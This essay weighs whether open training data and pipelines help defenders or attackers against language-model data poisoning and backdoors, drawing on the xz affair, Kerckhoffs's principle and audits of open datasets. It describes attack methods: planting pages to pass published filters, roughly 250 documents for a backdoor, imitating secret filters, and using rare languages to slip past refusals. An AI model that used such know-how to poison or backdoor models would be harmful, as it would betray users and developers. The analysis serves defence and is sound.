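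But no such test can show that the developer used nothing else. An auditor can't test every document that might exist, only those they have, and a dishonest developer won't hand over the poisoned ones. Even for a document the auditor does have, a negative result is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since the method identified only about one in eight scientific papers from the training data.

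### A perfect proof for a poisoned model

If volunteers replay every step of OPEN-1B and every hash matches, they have proved that Gensyn trained the model on exactly the data it published. Donaghy and colleagues built that dataset from four public collections, including FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. They relied mainly on filtering that the collections' publishers had already done. Their own filters selected for educational value, licence and file size, and removed empty documents.

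Suppose the prankster had earlier got 300 pages into FineWeb-Edu, each written like a cookery lesson and recommending cinnamon for anything made in a copper saucepan. Gensyn would download the pages in good faith and include them in the published dataset. The run uses 89% of each collection, so the model would train on about 267 of the pages. If learning this recommendation takes no more examples than the gibberish backdoor did, the model would learn it.

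The volunteers replay the steps that contain the prankster's pages, get the same weights as Gensyn, and confirm the hashes. Their proof is correct even though the model recommends cinnamon for fish soup. The proof does rule out poison in a secret dataset, so the cause of the recommendation must be among the 332 million published documents.

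## Whether publishing data and code helps defenders or attackers more

If OPEN-1B did recommend cinnamon for fish soup, anyone could download its training data, search it for mentions of copper saucepans and find the prankster's pages. Only a company's own staff could do this if the company had trained the same model on a secret dataset. But publication also helps the prankster, who can run the published filters on a page before putting it online and check later whether it got into the dataset.

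Developers of fully open models mostly say that openness makes their models more trustworthy. Zingg and colleagues argue that this claim rests on a poor comparison with open-source software. They work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities that developed Apertus, a fully open model.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and many eyes

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of how it works. The only secret should be the key, because users can replace a key whenever they think somebody has learned it. Similarly, the owner of a safe can change the combination if a burglar learns it, but has to buy another safe if the first was secure only because nobody knew about its weak hinge.

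Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply this history to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that secrecy can help a little, since an attacker first has to work out how a hidden system operates. But they object to relying on it, because developers who do so tend to feel safer than they are and miss the criticism that would have exposed their mistakes.

The "many eyes" argument for openness holds that if enough people look at a program, someone will notice each bug. When the US standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods, competitors have to publish their designs in full, and anyone may try to break them. Published attacks can also change how people behave. Experts had long doubted that "anonymised" records were anonymous, but according to Hall and colleagues, organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers had identified people in data from companies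 such as AOL and Netflix. Similarly, six maintainers of image datasets began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could swap the pictures.

However, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who has noted that open code is safer only if people actually study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. They also cite a concern that people who benefit from free software don't have a matching incentive to improve it.

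### The case that open developers make

*Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) says that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, rather than from a developer's assurances. One of its examples is a study that used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Outsiders couldn't have done this with a closed model. But those researchers knew what they were looking for, unlike someone searching for an unknown backdoor.

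EleutherAI puts more weight on accountability. *The Common Pile v0.1*, its announcement of a dataset of openly licensed and public-domain text, notes that some companies warn their models may contain knowledge of how to make dangerous weapons. If so, auditors need to be able to check whether these companies filter such knowledge out of their training data. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a US Senate forum that audits by company-approved outsiders are not enough.

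The Apertus team makes the broadest claims. Its co-leader Imanol Schlag said in EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* that fully open models "enable high-trust applications". An editor at a Swiss news outlet that runs Apertus on its own machines says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of the latest version, that "we know what we're building on". That is a fair claim about what went into the model, but it doesn't mean that anyone has read the 15 trillion tokens used to train the first version. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report, also titled *Apertus 1.5*, that readers can trace every claim in the report to something the project has released. But a reader who has the weights and the data still can't easily confirm that the weights were produced from that data.

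Kerckhoffs's principle is also awkward to apply here. A cipher with a public design is still protected by a secret key, but a training dataset has no key, and an attacker who can run a public pipeline's filters can look for text that passes them. Hall and colleagues describe a related difficulty. AI developers optimise for scores, and people who know how a score works can game it, so publishing the details may make the system less useful. They know of no good parallel in computer security. A quality filter for web pages is such a score. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a filter that works only while it is secret is a bad one, but nobody knows how to build a poison filter that keeps working against every attacker who has studied it.

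### What many eyes did for xz

XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files, is part of many versions of the Linux operating system. In 2022 its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as an "unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* documents that Collin accepted the first changes from a contributor using the name "Jia Tan" that year, while somebody else complained by email about the project's slow progress. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer too, and used that position to hide a backdoor in the code. The backdoor let an attacker run any code on an affected computer through OpenSSH, a program for logging in remotely, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered the backdoor after it had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed and some test versions of Linux.

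Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that remote logins on some test systems were using too much processor time and a debugging tool was reporting errors. Freund found the backdoor in XZ Utils by tracing both problems to its compression library, not by reviewing the code. Part of the backdoor was only in the project's released packages, not in its public code repository, so people who read only the repository couldn't have seen all of it.

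The case is therefore poor evidence that readers catch malicious code. Nobody stopped Jia Tan in the two years after Collin accepted those first changes, and the discovery depended on a curious engineer investigating a slow login. Openness did help once something looked wrong. Freund could trace the symptoms to the source code, other people could review everything Jia Tan had contributed, and Linux distributors could return to an older version. 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* treats the affair as a sign of both the weakness and the strength of open source.

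The attacker, Jia Tan, got in because an overworked volunteer granted permission to change the code, not because the code was public. A dataset with one or two maintainers has the same weakness whether or not its code is public, and a project can publish everything without accepting contributions from strangers.

A poisoned model would be harder to investigate than backdoored software. A backdoor learned in training doesn't slow the model down, so a drop in speed wouldn't reveal it. Comparing a released software package with its repository takes minutes, while checking a model against its training data could require training it again. Going back to an older version may not remove the backdoor, because the developer may have trained that version on the same web pages.

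Even for ordinary software, the evidence is mixed. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open-source and closed-source programs in the number or severity of security flaws.

### Reading, rebuilding and patching a model

Zingg and colleagues argue that open-source software earns trust because people can read the code, rebuild the program from it cheaply, and patch it when they find a flaw. They think all three are much harder with a language model.

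The argument that people can't check a release by reading it is strongest for pretraining data, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. The weights don't clearly show how the model will behave either. Cryptographers have proved that a developer can plant certain backdoors that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights, though a later proof shows that a protective wrapper can remove some backdoors without detecting them. But people can read other parts of a fully open release. They can read a small fine-tuning dataset, although attacks such as Phantom Transfer can get past a careful reader. They can also read the pipeline code. An attacker can poison a model by manipulating the order in which it sees harmless data, and a reviewer may be able to spot this in the published code that loads the data.

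On rebuilding, Zingg and colleagues are right that almost nobody can repeat the whole training of a large model and get the same weights. OPEN-1B is an exception, but a small and expensive one. Partial retraining is much more affordable, and they list it among the checks that openness allows. Olmo 3 gives an idea of the cost. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version at about 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and at $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate behind Ai2's estimate for its larger model, the stages would cost about this much to repeat:

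| Stage | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 213,000 | $430,000 |
| Second stage, with more maths and code | 100 billion | 3,600 | $7,000 |

A university group could afford to rerun the second stage, but the new weights would differ slightly from Ai2's, so comparing the two could miss a small backdoor. A user who distrusts Ai2's second stage can instead start from the published checkpoint before it, run this stage and the later ones on data they have checked, and use the resulting model. This removes anything Ai2 might have secretly added in those stages, though not poison from the main pretraining. Users can't do this with a closed model, and they usually can't with a model that has only open weights, because its developer has published neither the data nor the earlier checkpoints.

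Patching is the weakest of the three for models. A software patch often changes a few lines, but fine-tuning a flaw out of a model is unreliable and sometimes only hides it better, so a dependable repair may require training the model again. Closed developers have one advantage here, because a company that runs its model as a service can replace it for every user at once. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no established way to update their copies. The Apertus team partly addresses this by requiring users to register their agreement to its rules before downloading the model, which lets the team send them updates.

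Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI should learn from biosecurity rather than computer security, because flaws in both AI and biology are hard to fix. If publishing a flaw doesn't lead to a repair, it may mainly inform attackers.

However, part of Zingg and colleagues' argument about patching doesn't apply to poisoned data. They point out that someone who wants to misuse a model, for instance to get help with a weapon, will simply keep the old version, so a patch doesn't prevent the misuse. A backdoor usually harms the person who runs the model, who therefore has good reason to install a fix. Datasets are also easier to repair than models. After investigators found links to illegal images in LAION-5B, LAION released a cleaned version, which protects models trained later but not existing ones.

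Many of the dangers that Zingg and colleagues describe also come from open weights rather than open data. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety training, and attacks developed on an open model sometimes work on closed ones. Open data gives attackers less, though it may show them, for instance, which languages are rare in the safety examples, and requests in those languages are more likely to get past a model's refusals.

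### Three attackers

Publishing a dataset and its pipeline affects an outsider, an insider and a dishonest developer in different ways:

| Attacker | What changes for the attacker | What changes for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who posts text on the web | Can test pages against the filters and see which ones got in | Anyone can search the dataset after a warning |
| Insider | Has to hide the change from outsiders as well as colleagues | Anyone can rerun the filtering and compare the results |
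| Dishonest developer | Has to publish a believable dataset | Anyone can retrain some stages, but can't rule out secret data |

Secrecy does little to stop outsiders from tampering with training data, because closed developers also train on the public web. Mozilla notes that many AI companies rely on web-crawled data. A page planted by an attacker can end up in their datasets even if the attacker knows nothing about their filters.

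Knowing the filters makes the attack more efficient. Graf and colleagues assumed that their attacker could run the published tools while preparing the planted text. The comment's wording seems to matter little, because pages with planted comments passed the filters at a similar rate to pages with their original ones. Choosing the right pages should help much more. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker who posts only on pages with comments must leave about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the dataset. An attacker who first adds the comment to a stored copy of each page, runs the tools and posts only where the page passes might need little more than 250. The saving would be smaller in practice, because some pages will change before the next crawl.

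Knowing the filters hardly matters for a simple backdoor, since software can post 6,300 comments almost as easily as 250. It matters more for propaganda. To get three million comments into a dataset without knowing the filters, an attacker would have to post about 76 million, roughly one for every page with comments in a monthly crawl. An attacker who knew the filters might need only three or four million, and a smaller campaign is also harder to notice.

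An attacker targeting a closed developer could practise on published filters and hope that the developer's secret ones are similar. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

Open data lets defenders follow up on a warning. When researchers identify a propaganda site, they can look up its pages in an open dataset. DFRLab couldn't do this for Llama, so it had to infer from the model's answers what Meta might have trained it on. Outsiders can't audit a closed dataset, so they depend on the developer to check it and report the findings.

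Publishing training data hinders insiders more than other attackers. Filtering web pages doesn't require the thousands of GPUs that training does, and Ai2 has published the tools it used for Olmo 3. An outsider can run such tools on the raw crawl and look for documents in the dataset that shouldn't be there. If an employee had added 250 documents by hand, none of them would match a page in Common Crawl. The check works less well for model-generated text, which has no source page. A careful insider could also put the documents on the web first, but the documents would then have to get through the crawler and the filters like anyone else's.

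Open data protects users least from a dishonest developer, who can leave the poisoned documents out of the published dataset. Zingg and colleagues worry that users will trust such a developer's model more because it looks transparent. They add that the EU's AI Act reduces some obligations for open-source models, so these may also get less official scrutiny. Still, a dishonest developer has an even easier task with a closed model, because it doesn't have to publish a dataset that hides the poisoning. It can also change the model behind its service at any time, or give certain users a different one, which isn't possible with weights that people have already downloaded.

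For poisoned training data, openness therefore seems to help defenders more than attackers, though not by much. It mainly saves attackers effort on something they could already do, while it lets defenders do things they otherwise couldn't, if somebody does the work. Zingg and colleagues are more pessimistic and write that open data and weights don't meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. That is a reasonable summary of searches for an unknown backdoor, but it understates what people can do once they have a lead.

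Public audits give some support to the view that publishing data helps defenders. They found illegal images in LAION-5B and passports in CommonPool only because those datasets were open, though closed datasets may contain the same kinds of material. However, none of these audits found a planted backdoor.

Research on poisoning also depends heavily on openness. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia from its published checkpoints, Hu and colleagues used FineWeb, and Graf and colleagues needed Dolma 3's filters to estimate how many comments would pass them. Attackers can read these papers too, but closed developers use the same findings to protect their own models. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge that much of what is known about the security of language models comes from work on open ones.

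### Between open and closed

A developer might publish its data but keep one filter secret, though attackers could probably work out what the filter does. Common Crawl's raw pages and the finished dataset are both public, so anyone can compare them to see which pages the filters removed. An attacker could then train a classifier on millions of these examples to imitate the filters. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests treating the secret filter like a key and changing it before each new crawl, so that old imitations stop working. But keeping the filter secret also prevents outsiders from rerunning the whole pipeline, which was their best check on an insider.

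Keeping tests secret is easier to justify. The Apertus team publishes its weights, data and code, but withholds its criteria for manually testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, because they could be useful to an attacker. It gives outside testers early access to its models and provides a review report on request. A developer could also withhold the questions it uses to look for backdoors, and write new ones if they leak.

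Meiklejohn and colleagues propose partial disclosure for developers who can't publish their data. The developer publishes only the root of the dataset's hash tree, and can later prove whether a given document is in the dataset. A simple way to prove that a document is absent is to sort the hashes before building the tree. The cookbook's four files had the hashes 12, 31, 45 and 78. If somebody asks about a recipe with the hash 50, the publisher shows that 45 and 78 are next to each other in the sorted list, so 50 isn't in it.

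Such a proof could settle whether a company's declared dataset contains a known poisoned page. But it covers only the exact text of that page, and it doesn't show that the company trained its model on the declared dataset alone.

The developer can also open its data to selected auditors. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a government or an outside firm could examine a closed model's data under a confidentiality agreement, and make unannounced checks that the company still serves the model it promised. An attacker learns nothing from this, and a paid auditor may look more thoroughly than volunteers would. But fewer people examine the data, and if the company chooses them, Biderman's objection applies. Auditors may also approve data that the company never used, and their official approval would then lead people to trust the model without good reason. To prevent this, auditors would have to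 observe the training or repeat parts of it, which a company could allow without publishing anything.

How much to publish also depends on who will use the model. Zingg and colleagues think that open weights alone may be the best choice for people who want to run and adapt a model themselves, because such users can do little with the data. This seems to undervalue a list of the datasets the developer used, with a hash for each version. If someone finds poison in a public dataset, everyone who runs the model can check the list to see whether the model is affected, and an attacker learns very little from the list.

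Companies also have a legal reason not to publish even a list of their datasets, since it can be used as evidence in a copyright case. EleutherAI reports that lawsuits over training data have hardly changed what developers collect but have made them far more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that they couldn't publish their work on data because of legal risk.
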